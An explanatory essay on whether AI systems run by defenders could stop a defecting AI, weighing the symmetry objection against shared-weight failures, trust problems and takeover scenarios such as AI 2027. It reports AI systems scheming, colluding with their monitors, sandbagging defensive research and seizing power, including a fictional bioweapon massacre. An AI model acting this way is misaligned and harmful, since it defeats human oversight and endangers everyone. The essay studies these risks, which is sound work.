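# Whether defenders' own AI could stop a defecting AI system

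## The claim that integrated AI could win, and the reply to it

Researchers who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable a system would have to be to overpower humanity. The best-known answer is that it would have to be far more intelligent than any person. Others argue that a modest edge in intelligence might be enough if AI systems already route freight, move money, write software and aim weapons, because a system that turned on the people it works for would not first have to gain control of these things. The usual reply is that, even so, the same people would have other AI systems, just as deeply integrated, to use against it. Much of the disagreement is about how many of those other systems would work, and keep working, when one turned.

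### Why integration lowers the bar

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith described the usual background to the worry in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote that intelligence combined with agency is an enormously powerful force, and that people who build agents much more intelligent than themselves are "playing with fire". In stories that start from there, the system begins with almost nothing. It has to get off its developers' computers, find money and hardware, win over or deceive some people, and then obtain weapons or an equivalent. Somebody could notice and switch it off at any step, so it needs great intelligence to succeed.

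Integration is the degree to which AI systems carry out or control the work of firms, governments, infrastructure and armed forces. The more integrated AI is, the fewer steps a defecting system has left to take. A system that already runs a port's cranes and schedules does not need to break in, because its operators gave it the passwords, and its ordinary work gives it cover. The researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) pointed out in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence. A dangerous system would therefore need only the particular abilities that a takeover requires, and how strong those abilities had to be would depend on how good the world's defences were.

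Control can also be informal. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it.

AI can become integrated into the economy and armed forces without anyone planning it. Employers automate labour to cut costs and improve efficiency and quality, and Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, treated the resulting gradual transfer of responsibilities as a route to AI dominance separate from any sudden leap in ability. Armed forces face the same pressure more strongly. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders who compare human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper machines will inevitably favour the machines, since holding back can look irresponsible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists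 ways an automated army can then be taken over, including political subversion, backdoors, instructions that insiders slip in, and cyberattack, which, unlike bombing, leaves the attacker in command of the equipment. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, brings these ideas together in a scenario where AIs work throughout the economy and may operate robots and weapons.

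The world of late 2026 is a long way from that. In US Census Bureau figures of 22 October 2026, 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees reported recent use of AI in some business function (charted in Simon Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Firms can also use AI without integrating it. When Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme in August, 86% had adopted AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Earlier in the year, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries about the previous three years, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026).

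All three surveys polled only businesses, not armed forces or governments. They also don't measure how many decisions an AI system could make that nobody could reverse, and the argument depends on that number. The argument is conditional on a level of integration that does not yet exist, so it is only as strong as the expectation that integration will keep deepening.

### Defection, shared weights and decisive advantage

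Defection means an AI system acting against the people it works for. The system can attack, as when one in charge of drones turns them on its own side, or commit sabotage, as when one that writes software deliberately leaves security holes in it. It can also withdraw, meaning it stops doing work that others depend on. Withdrawal can do harm without weapons or victory in a fight. If a freight system withdraws, the damage grows with the number of warehouses that can no longer operate without it.

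The usual reason for expecting defection is misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned system might behave well until defection looked likely to succeed, a pattern theorists call the treacherous turn. People could also lose control without any defection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that their own control erodes. Defenders' AI, meaning the AI systems people would use to detect, resist or replace a defecting one, would not obviously help in such cases, and more of it might make the reliance worse.

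Two technical terms are important to the reply. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and its weights are the numbers it learned in training. A company can run a million copies of a model from one set of weights, so any fault in the weights is present in every copy. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share weights, a base model or a training process. Its members can differ in size and purpose and still inherit the same fault. Human institutions seldom have this problem to the same degree, because one officer taking a bribe is only weak evidence that the next one would. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws the same contrast, arguing that systems built on humans are inherently less likely to have correlated failures.

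One standard for winning is a decisive strategic advantage, the term the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead, in technology and other things, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". How large a lead is needed depends on the holder's situation. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The reply that defenders' AI could stop a defecting system relies on this point, since anything that strengthens the opposition increases the lead needed to win.

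A system could fall well short of that bar and still do terrible harm, so defenders could prevent a takeover without preventing a disaster. Sotala coined the term "major strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, which he defined as ten million or more deaths. An AI that expected a rival to strike first might act from such a position without waiting for a stronger one.

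Carlsmith later asked who would have to hold the advantage, and in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) he separated four cases:

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other.
- **Coordination:** a set of agents would succeed if they acted together, and they are able to arrange it.
- **Short-term correlation:** the agents arrange nothing, but enough of them seek power within a short period that nearly all humans lose theirs.
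- **Long-term correlation:** the same thing happens over a long period, which gives people more time to catch one case before the next begins.

Carlsmith thinks that people might well keep any single agent from ever holding a unilateral advantage, by making sure that the rest of the world stays strong enough to oppose it. But this defense may itself depend on powerful AI. Defenders may need a superintelligent cybersecurity system to stop a superintelligent hacker, and an automated army to stop another automated army. If agents B, C and D hold agent A in check, all four could then win by coordinating. Carlsmith does not think this follows automatically, since B, C and D might have no private channel through which to conspire, and tools that are not agents could do part of the defending. But he expects that some set of agents will eventually be able to win by coordinating if development continues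 unabated.

### The symmetry objection

The reply to the argument from integration is the symmetry objection. In its plainest form it runs:

1. Integration gives an AI system things it would otherwise have had to acquire: access, money, machines, perhaps weapons.
2. Integration gives the same kinds of things to the AI systems around it, which other firms and governments run.
3. When one system defects, most of the others go on working for the people who run them.
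4. Those people can direct enough of that AI against the defector, soon enough to matter.
5. Whether a defector has a decisive strategic advantage depends on its lead over everyone who opposes it.
6. So integration strengthens the defector and its opponents together, and gives the defector no net advantage.

Premise 1 is the original argument, and premise 5 follows from the definition. Premise 2 seems fairly safe unless one company ends up running nearly everything. The argument therefore depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. Its conclusion also goes slightly too far, because both sides can gain the same kinds of power without gaining the same amount.

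Premise 3 does not require every other system to be loyal. *The Polarity Problem* argues this by comparing two cases. If a single superintelligence has a ten per cent chance of being aligned with human interests, humanity's chances are about the same. If there are many superintelligences and ten per cent of them are aligned, humanity is certain to have some advocates, and a critical mass of them may be enough for it to survive. The comparison is a good one, but it assumes that each system's loyalty is independent of the others'. If they all run on the same weights, either all of them are aligned or none is, and the chance is again about ten per cent.

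Critics of the objection make three main replies. Defenders' AI may share the attacker's weights or flaws, in which case whatever made one system defect or disabled it can do the same to the rest. Nobody can verify that defenders' AI is trustworthy, so people may not dare to use it even when it is. The attacker also chooses when to act, so the defenders must always be ready.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI agents in finance, presents both sides of the dispute. It argues that agentic AI "arms the defender as well as the attacker" through automated monitoring, response and patching. But it also finds that monitors that share a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses) share a blind spot, which can be covered only by adding monitors that observe in different ways, not by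 adding more copies of the same one. This result comes from a mathematical model of financial crises and depends on that model's assumptions, but its logic carries over to any defence that consists of many copies of one thing.

### An invented account in 100 units

An invented example can put the objection and the replies to it on one scale. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. Suppose the world's AI capacity is 100 units, each made up of a hundredth of the computing power that runs AI, plus the models running on it and the equipment they control. One day, 30 units defect.

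The symmetry objection counts 70 against 30 and stops. The rejoinders go on subtracting:

| What happens | Units lost to the defence | Defenders' units left | Attacker's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units defect | – | 70 | 30 |
| Units that share the attacker's flaw fail | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Operators switch off units that nobody can vouch for | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Units go to replace the work that stopped | 10 | 15 | 30 |

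The 25 share a weakness with the defectors, either because they belong to the same model family or for some other reason. They don't join the attack but stop being useful, perhaps because the attacker knows which input will break them. The 20 may be loyal, but their operators have watched 30 units turn without warning and have no test to distinguish a loyal unit from one waiting to defect, so they shut the 20 down. The last 10 work and their operators trust them, but they are needed to run the payments and hospital supplies that the defecting units used to handle. The defenders, who outnumbered the defecting units by more than two to one, are now outnumbered two to one. This can happen even if the attacker is no more intelligent than the systems it faces.

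Some of the losses matter more than others. If defenders removed only the shared flaw, they would have 40 units against 30. Solving only the problem of trust would give them 35, and avoiding only the replacement work would give them 25, which would still leave them behind. They could lose 39 of their 70 units and still have a bare lead, but in the example they lose 55.

The size of the defecting group can vary too. If the defenders lost no units, a defecting group would need 50 to match them. In the example, the defenders keep 15 of their 70 units, or about 21%. At that rate, a group of about 18 units would match what the defenders keep of the other 82.

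Some of the table's simplifications favour the attacker and others favour the defence. The table applies the three losses to separate units, but they could overlap. If the 20 units that operators switched off were all among the 25 that would have failed anyway, the defence would have 35 left and would still be ahead. The attacker's 30 units lose nothing, although they might be several agents with different goals, or depend on electricity that the defenders control. The table also assumes that no defending unit changes sides, and each one that did would take one unit from the defence and add one to the attacker. It treats a unit of attack as equal to a unit of defence, when one might be worth several of the other. The attacker's choice of day has no row of its own, but it would affect the size of the other rows, because a system that can wait can choose a day when more work depends on it and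 fewer people are watching.

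## The case that defenders' AI restores the balance

People who think defenders' AI could hold a defector in check give several independent reasons. Some think a machine built only to stop a rogue system would be stronger than the rogue system, so a unit of defence in the 100-unit example should count for more than a unit of attack. Others expect a defector's opponents to gain power about as fast as it does. A less common view is that people could defend themselves with AI that has no long-range goals and so has no reason to defect. Some also doubt that any single system would hold enough power to win, or would gain by trying.

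### A machine built to stop another machine

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that the article set off on Facebook with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others.

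Russell objected that a machine doesn't need such a drive to be dangerous. He described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person has some small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Pressing the button is part of the best plan for getting the coffee. "Instrumental convergence" is the general idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to protect itself and gather power.

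LeCun relied mostly on safeguards. He thought people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a super-powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that they could always correct the objective when something went wrong. Defensive AI came last in his list of "escalating solutions", in case the safeguards failed, which he considered unlikely. He wrote that a second machine, "designed solely to neutralize" the rogue one, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared these machines to a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans.

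Zador's version depends on the robot's incentives rather than on who would win a fight. In Russell's toy problem, the robot faces no penalty for pressing the button. If people built protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots, pressing it would be much riskier and might no longer be the best plan. Russell called this solution "frankly terrifying". AI researcher Yoshua Bengio took him to mean that the protectors would carry weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun's comparison with the police answers only part of this worry, because a misaligned protector might ignore the limits of its jurisdiction.

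LeCun's argument depends most on the premise that specialised machines beat general ones in an open contest, and he offered no evidence for it beyond the general rule. The rule has exceptions. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, Go and shogi by a single method, beat Stockfish, an engine that people had built for chess alone, though Stockfish later recovered. Chess also favours the specialist, because both players know which game they are playing. Defenders can specialise in stopping drones or cyberattacks, but the attacker may use neither. Still, the advantage from specialising would not have to be large to matter. The defence in the 100-unit example ended with 15 units against 30, so it would match the attacker if each of its units were worth two of the attacker's. But somebody would have to give the specialised machine its "similar" share of computing power before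 the attack, when that power could be used to make money elsewhere.

### The second-strongest AI

When LeCun was writing, essentially no AI system was autonomous, as he noted. Six years later, in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a detailed scenario to which the argument could be applied. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings.

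In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's researchers suspect that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, but the company keeps using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Three older models monitor Agent-5, but two are obsolete and the third, Agent-4, is colluding with it. Agent-5 gains a trusted role in the American government and armed forces. China's leading model, also misaligned, makes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans. In 2029 a treaty replaces both models with a joint one, Consensus-1, which has no rival. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray once almost everyone carries them, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

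Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain and writes often about defensive technology, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives one side godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they are. He accepted that many of the defences he proposed would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. But the scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, even in its bad ending, and Buterin argued that if technology advances that quickly, defenders' technology should too.

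He began with the biological attack and proposed three layers of protection:

- **Cleaner air:** filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light would cut the spread of airborne disease about fourfold.
- **Instant testing:** people would learn within hours that they were infected and could isolate themselves, which would cut it about threefold.
- **Stronger immunity:** even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways would cut it about 1.5-fold.

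These multiply to 18, and Buterin gives the total as perhaps 10 to 20. He concludes that no existing airborne disease, even measles, could keep spreading, which is true near the top of his range but not near the bottom. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one measles patient infects 12 to 18 people in a population with no immunity, and an outbreak dies out when that number falls below one. An 18-fold cut brings it to between 0.67 and 1, but a tenfold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread. The layers also multiply only if they work independently and nearly everyone has them. Buterin says his figures are far from the theoretical best, and he adds another defence, devices that continuously read the genetic sequences of viruses in the environment. These could detect a previously unseen virus, so a quietly spreading weapon would be unlikely to reach the whole world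 without setting off alarms.

Buterin argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, "the world's second-strongest AI" can install some sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. The second AI wouldn't have to match the strongest, because installing this equipment is much easier than building factories and solar farms on that scale.

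He accepts that a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and his layers don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). But he thinks neither could give the AI the sudden, clean victory in the scenario, and defenders may not need a clean victory of their own. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would at least partly fail might be enough to deter it.

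For the defences to protect more than a few enthusiasts, Buterin sets three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
2. The leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
3. It does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments build varied local systems or all buy from the same contractor. On the second, he admits that if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, it will find many bugs. Once developers have similar tools, they can find the bugs before releasing the software, so he expects defenders to have the advantage in the end, though he acknowledges that most experts are less optimistic. On the third, he wants people to have AI that runs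 on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that anyone facing a super-persuader would have a slightly weaker AI analysing its claims. Getting this to everyone in a short time would be very hard, but he thinks it might be enough to reach politicians, civil servants and some corporate staff, many of whom already consult several AIs.

But at least the first and third preconditions fail in the scenario well before the attack. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into formerly human areas because it has captured government and media, and AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of control. Agent-5 gains influence by lobbying, trading favours and giving good advice, and AI 2027 suggests the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A loyal analyser on an official's phone could help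 them spot a scam, but it would have a harder time protecting them from an adviser whose advice is usually excellent. The second-strongest AI in the story, the Chinese model, has joined the attackers. So the disagreement with Buterin is more about whether people would still be choosing varied systems and advisers from 2027 to 2029 than about whether lamps and filters would work in 2030.

Buterin's argument depends most on the followers staying within reach of the leader, and he acknowledges that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, he explained that whether the followers keep up depends on how AI grows. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery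 that multiplies someone's effective computing power by a hundred, because the first to find it could use it to find the next ones before anybody else.

One AI's lead over another can hold steady or widen, depending on whether growth rates rise with capability. Suppose one AI starts out twice as capable as another. If both double every year, the lead stays at two to one. If instead each one's growth rate is proportional to its capability, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast in percentage terms, and the leader's capability approaches infinity at a finite date. Halfway to that date the lead is three to one, and nine-tenths of the way there it is eleven to one, even though the follower never slows down.

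AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises the group's earlier scenario. Because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, it gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only one month behind. This seems to concede something to Buterin, but a month can be a long lead if AI is doing the research. AI 2027 supposes that a superintelligent AI researcher would make AI research go 250 times faster, so a one-month lead would be worth about 21 years of progress at the human pace.

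Buterin therefore thinks that building a single dominant AI and hoping it is aligned may reduce safety, because it removes the means of resisting if that AI turns out to be misaligned. He thinks opposing open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) becomes riskier for the same reason, though he still favours slowing the arrival of superintelligence. He prefers defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to ones that hunt down attackers, since a powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting attackers and use it to attack. He calls both his own arguments and the scenario's speculative.

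Buterin's remarks in 2026 put more weight on keeping people involved. In February he told a developer of an AI agent that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" was not good for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a podcast conversation from May, discusses the risks of relying too much on automated systems, and "sanctuary technology" that gives people safety without taking away their freedom. These remarks do not withdraw his 2025 argument, and locally run, loyal AI fits them well. They are harder to reconcile with the part of the argument in which the second-strongest AI re-equips the world's buildings within a few years, because installing and operating defences at that speed would leave people further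 from the decisions.

### Defenders with short-term AI

All the defenders discussed so far could in principle defect themselves. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggested a way around this. They accepted that AI would surpass people in many technical fields. But they thought the contest that matters is between AI systems with long-term goals and humans helped by AI systems with short-term goals, rather than between AI and humans, as people usually picture it. They imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI.

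A goal is long-term, in their sense, if pursuing it takes planning over long periods and among many other agents, on the scale of taking over the world. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge or writing software to a specification are short-term goals, because somebody can judge the result on its own merits. AI with short-term goals can still act in the world, for example by driving cars or trading shares.

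Barak and Edelman then argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. The second is necessary because a rogue system has to beat the humans of its own time, equipped with all the short-term AI they have by then, rather than the humans of 2022.

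They doubt this second hypothesis mainly because the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but over longer periods both get closer to guessing the average. If politics and business are similar, even an extremely intelligent planner would soon run out of useful things to calculate. They also think it is difficult to train AI on long tasks. If a system is rewarded only at the end and each step might lead to a dead end, the useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of a dead end per step, about 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, and about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. Even if developers do build a strong long-term AI, they might be able to extract short-term modules that keep most of its abilities.

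Barak and Edelman use scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence about long-range planning. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the distribution. This is weak evidence about AI, because all the scores fall within the human range, and a system far outside that range might find uses for intelligence that no human could.

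The essay mentions a counterexample from chess in a footnote. Teams of a human and a chess engine used to beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer helped. A reader of the essay also pointed out that an AI would need to find only one long-range plan that humans can't match, while the argument has to rule out all of them.

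Barak and Edelman's argument depends most on the premise that short-term AI will be almost as strong as long-term AI in whatever decides the conflict. Developers have since put a lot of effort into longer tasks. Buterin wrote in 2025 that the length of task AI can complete alone had been doubling every seven months. In January 2026 METR, an organisation that measures this, reported that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. This counts against the idea that training on long tasks would prove too difficult. It counts much less against the point about chaos, since even the longest of these tasks are tiny compared with a plan that lasts for years and involves millions of people.

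If the premise holds, it does more to answer the symmetry objection than the other arguments do, because it addresses trust as well as strength. In the 100-unit example, operators switched off 20 units because they couldn't tell which ones were waiting to defect. A system that cannot plan beyond its current task cannot wait for a later chance to defect. Barak and Edelman admit that training on short tasks might produce long-term goals by accident, but they think avoiding this would be easier than aligning an AI meant to have such goals.

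### Many rivals under one law

The economist Robin Hanson would not expect a contest between a defecting AI and defenders' AI. Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, treats AI as one more broad technology, like energy or transport, with many suppliers selling systems of similar ability at similar prices. In his view, these systems improve gradually, and each is about as specialised as a human worker. He argues that people mostly hurt one another through roles such as employer, landlord, criminal or soldier, and that competition limits the harm, since tenants can move and armies face other armies. AIs that took over these roles would have AI competitors, and the people dealing with them would have AI advisers.

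Hanson gives the example of an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars. If it stopped picking up passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran an entire army and stopped obeying its government would be worse, because it might do substantial damage before the government could cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals carry out coups too, and he thinks the usual methods for dealing with them seem sufficient. He sees no reason to worry more about someone else losing control of a firm or army to an AI than to a group of people. For losses to bystanders, as with self-driving cars, he would rely on liability insurance.

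Insurance works for car crashes because the insurer and the courts are still there afterwards, but it would be no help after a successful coup. So Hanson relies on competition for the worst cases. His most important premise is that AI progress won't be "lumpy", meaning that no team will find a few insights that put its system far beyond all the others at once. He argues that big jumps happen in narrow areas but average out across a field as broad as all mental tasks. Buterin needs a similar premise, but he worries that accelerating growth could widen a lead even without a sudden jump, a possibility Hanson's argument doesn't really address.

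Matthew Barnett, who has written a lot about the economics of AI, comes closer to considering what a defecting system would want. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AIs will have values different from ours and a reason to hide them while they are weak. But he thinks they would then compromise and trade within a system of law, much as people do now. Because that law would develop from present institutions, humans would probably keep many of their rights and much of their property even after becoming relatively weak.

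Barnett argues that although wealth among people, revenue among firms and power among nations are all very unequal, one party seldom holds more than 80% of the total. AIs could get around this by uniting, but he expects their ability to coordinate to grow gradually, so people would see the danger building and could pull back. He also doubts that copies of one model would automatically act together. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that developers can also make collusion difficult by design. The 80% figure offers limited reassurance, though, because the attacker in the 100-unit example won with 30 units.

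His other reason is that taking over may not be worth it even for an AI that could do it. War uses up resources and can be lost, while an AI that wants paperclips could get rich and buy them. If humans are weak enough to defeat easily, they are also not much of a threat, so the AI would gain little by defeating them.

Invented numbers can again illustrate this. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1, fighting for it destroys a tenth of that value, and losing leaves the AI with nothing. An AI whose lawful position is worth 0.5 should attack only if its chance of winning is above about 56%. If its lawful position is worth only 0.01, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Buterin's deterrent works by lowering the chance of winning, so it has little effect on an AI with so little to lose.

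Barnett's argument therefore depends most on the premise that obeying the law will keep serving the AI's own goals well compared with taking everything. That is plausible for an agent with tastes like ours, which values each additional gain less than the last. It is less plausible for an AI that wants as much of something as possible, and so could always use more resources, or for one that expects its owners to replace it with a newer model next year. Revolutions do happen, and Barnett himself put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years or so at perhaps 10%. He thought it might be significantly more likely in the very long run.

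## The case that the symmetry fails, or has to be built

Most arguments that defenders' AI could stop a defecting system depend on some other capable systems continuing to work for people. The opposing case is that they might not, and that nobody could arrange for them to do so once an attack had begun.

### When the systems that should respond fail too

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world that uses AI nearly everywhere and gradually loses control of it, in contrast to the usual picture of one powerful system that surprises its makers. Developers train AI by trying many variations and keeping the ones that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because good scores would bring it more influence. Developers therefore can't use scores to distinguish it from a system that simply does its job,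 and if people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, they reward systems for seeming trustworthy.

Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking AI systems "immune systems". They work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge over the influence-seeker. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the immune system has to be automated too, and if that relies heavily on machine learning, the immune system comes under the same pressure to seek influence. This argument applies to LeCun's idea of a machine police force even if the police and the criminals don't share weights, since two unrelated companies could each produce an influence-seeker through ordinary training.

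Christiano describes a point after which people could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at around the same time. An influence-seeking system does best by being useful until that point, but afterwards it may gain more from a collapse than from continuing to behave. He expects the collapse to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail under the strain and worsen the disruption, which would push more systems into conditions unlike those in their training.

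In the 100-unit example, suppose people could recover from losing 40 units in an ordinary year but only 25 in the middle of a war, and 30 units fail. In the ordinary year, the other 70 have no new reason to misbehave, and the defenders have most of the support that the symmetry objection predicts. In the war, every influence-seeking unit among the 70 has a reason to stop cooperating, even without coordinating with the others. The number of defectors therefore depends on how well people could cope without them, whereas the earlier table fixed it at 30.

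There may be no battle. Christiano imagines military leaders issuing an order that is ignored. They panic and respond strongly, but their response may run into the same problem. He also doubts that people would get enough warning. Reducing their dependence on AI would be expensive, so they might wait for a clear sign of danger. If they dealt well with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one.

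In the discussion under the essay, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have reason to police one another. He pointed out that humanity might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords without especially strong coordination. For Ngo, the key question was whether a group of systems able to cause a catastrophe, and to benefit from it, would coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. By this test, an AI that runs an army might be a worry, though Hanson's taxi scheduler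 is not much of one.

Christiano's own forecast was milder than his story. He wrote in the comments that his median outcome was one where people avoid catastrophe. Even in the typical future where they fail, he expected that they could build "AIs that help defend them from other AIs", and that this defence would break down only quite late. Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, thought such in-between states were unstable, because people with fairly aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI, while people who had lost the power to correct their AI would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine an exception in which AI took over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control.

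### Counting AIs instead of owners

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky called the balance of power a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. But he wrote that if AIs collectively have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. For example, if ten companies have ten AIs each, and all 100 AIs share a goal that the companies don't, there is no real balance of power among the AIs.

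Karnofsky estimated how quickly AIs could become numerous. He assumed that training the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would take 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a combined 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, before any of them earns money to rent more hardware. He took the inputs from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and adjusted them for AI that arrives around 2036.

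The essay assumes that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity and defers the question of why they would. It shows that having many owners is no protection if the AIs share an aim, but it gives no reason to think they would share one. One of its side arguments supports the opposing case. Karnofsky thought that a world with very few AIs could in many ways be more dangerous, because a single escaped AI could copy itself with little competition for things like server space. If he is right, ordinary AIs hinder an escaped one just by being there.

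### Who would build the defences

Buterin assumed the second-strongest AI would stay outside any such bloc. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong with comments. He agreed with much of it, including the danger of relying on a single dominant AI, and thought real events would probably be messier than the scenario's clean biological attack. His main objection was that by 2028 the human side would have no strong AI left. The leading companies would have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors, and the scenario's Chinese model was as misaligned as the American one. Academics or a minor company might eventually learn how to build an aligned AI of human ability, but too late, and OpenBrain's AI might delay them with regulation and distractions.

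A lot depends on the disappearance of those competitors. Kokotajlo described a merger of the American projects as his "headcanon" and acknowledged that the ending in which everyone dies doesn't really discuss it. He said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would also need an aligned model, and he expected that making a model safe would set a company back by more than three months. His group's 2026 scenario has two rivals only one month behind, which meets the first condition but leaves open whether anyone's model is aligned.

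Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made what may be a more damaging point in the same discussion. If all the best AIs belong to one coalition, that coalition would also supply the filters, sensors and tests, and it could fail to produce whatever would block a takeover, or produce a poor version. Demski thought Buterin's argument needed a world with far more independent centres of power. He wasn't sure that even hundreds or thousands of top AI companies would provide one, because they would all train on similar data with similar methods. The real market is much narrower. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites 2025 figures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, though that market share doesn't show that the three companies' models would go wrong together.

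Even good defences might prevent only a quick defeat. In Kokotajlo's example, France's power grid might withstand superintelligent hackers, but its army would still face a huge force of robots and drones built in both America and China. He shared Buterin's preference for protecting victims over hunting attackers, but didn't think people would always have the choice. Police hunt murderers, for example, because nobody can give everyone enough armour to make murder impossible.

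### Defensive research done badly on purpose

Demski's point depends on an AI being able to sabotage defensive work without getting caught. This is usually called sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could accelerate its own development, doubted that sandbagging would be safe for the AI, because if people noticed that it had missed an insight it should have had, they could train away the behaviour and perhaps its misalignment as well.

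Kokotajlo thought a misaligned AI could quite easily get away with conspicuously funding all kinds of defensive projects except the ones that would stop it. He compared the AI to OpenAI. A company that cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, he argued, would spend money on pioneering better ways to govern itself and lobby to make them mandatory. He said OpenAI doesn't do this, yet few people find it suspicious because there is no strong consensus that it obviously should.

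Davidson then proposed a test in which OpenBrain's employees ask their model, Agent-1, for the 50 most promising lines of defensive research and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts come up with a great idea that the model missed, that is some evidence of misalignment, and the company can train against it. He admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to this much trouble and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

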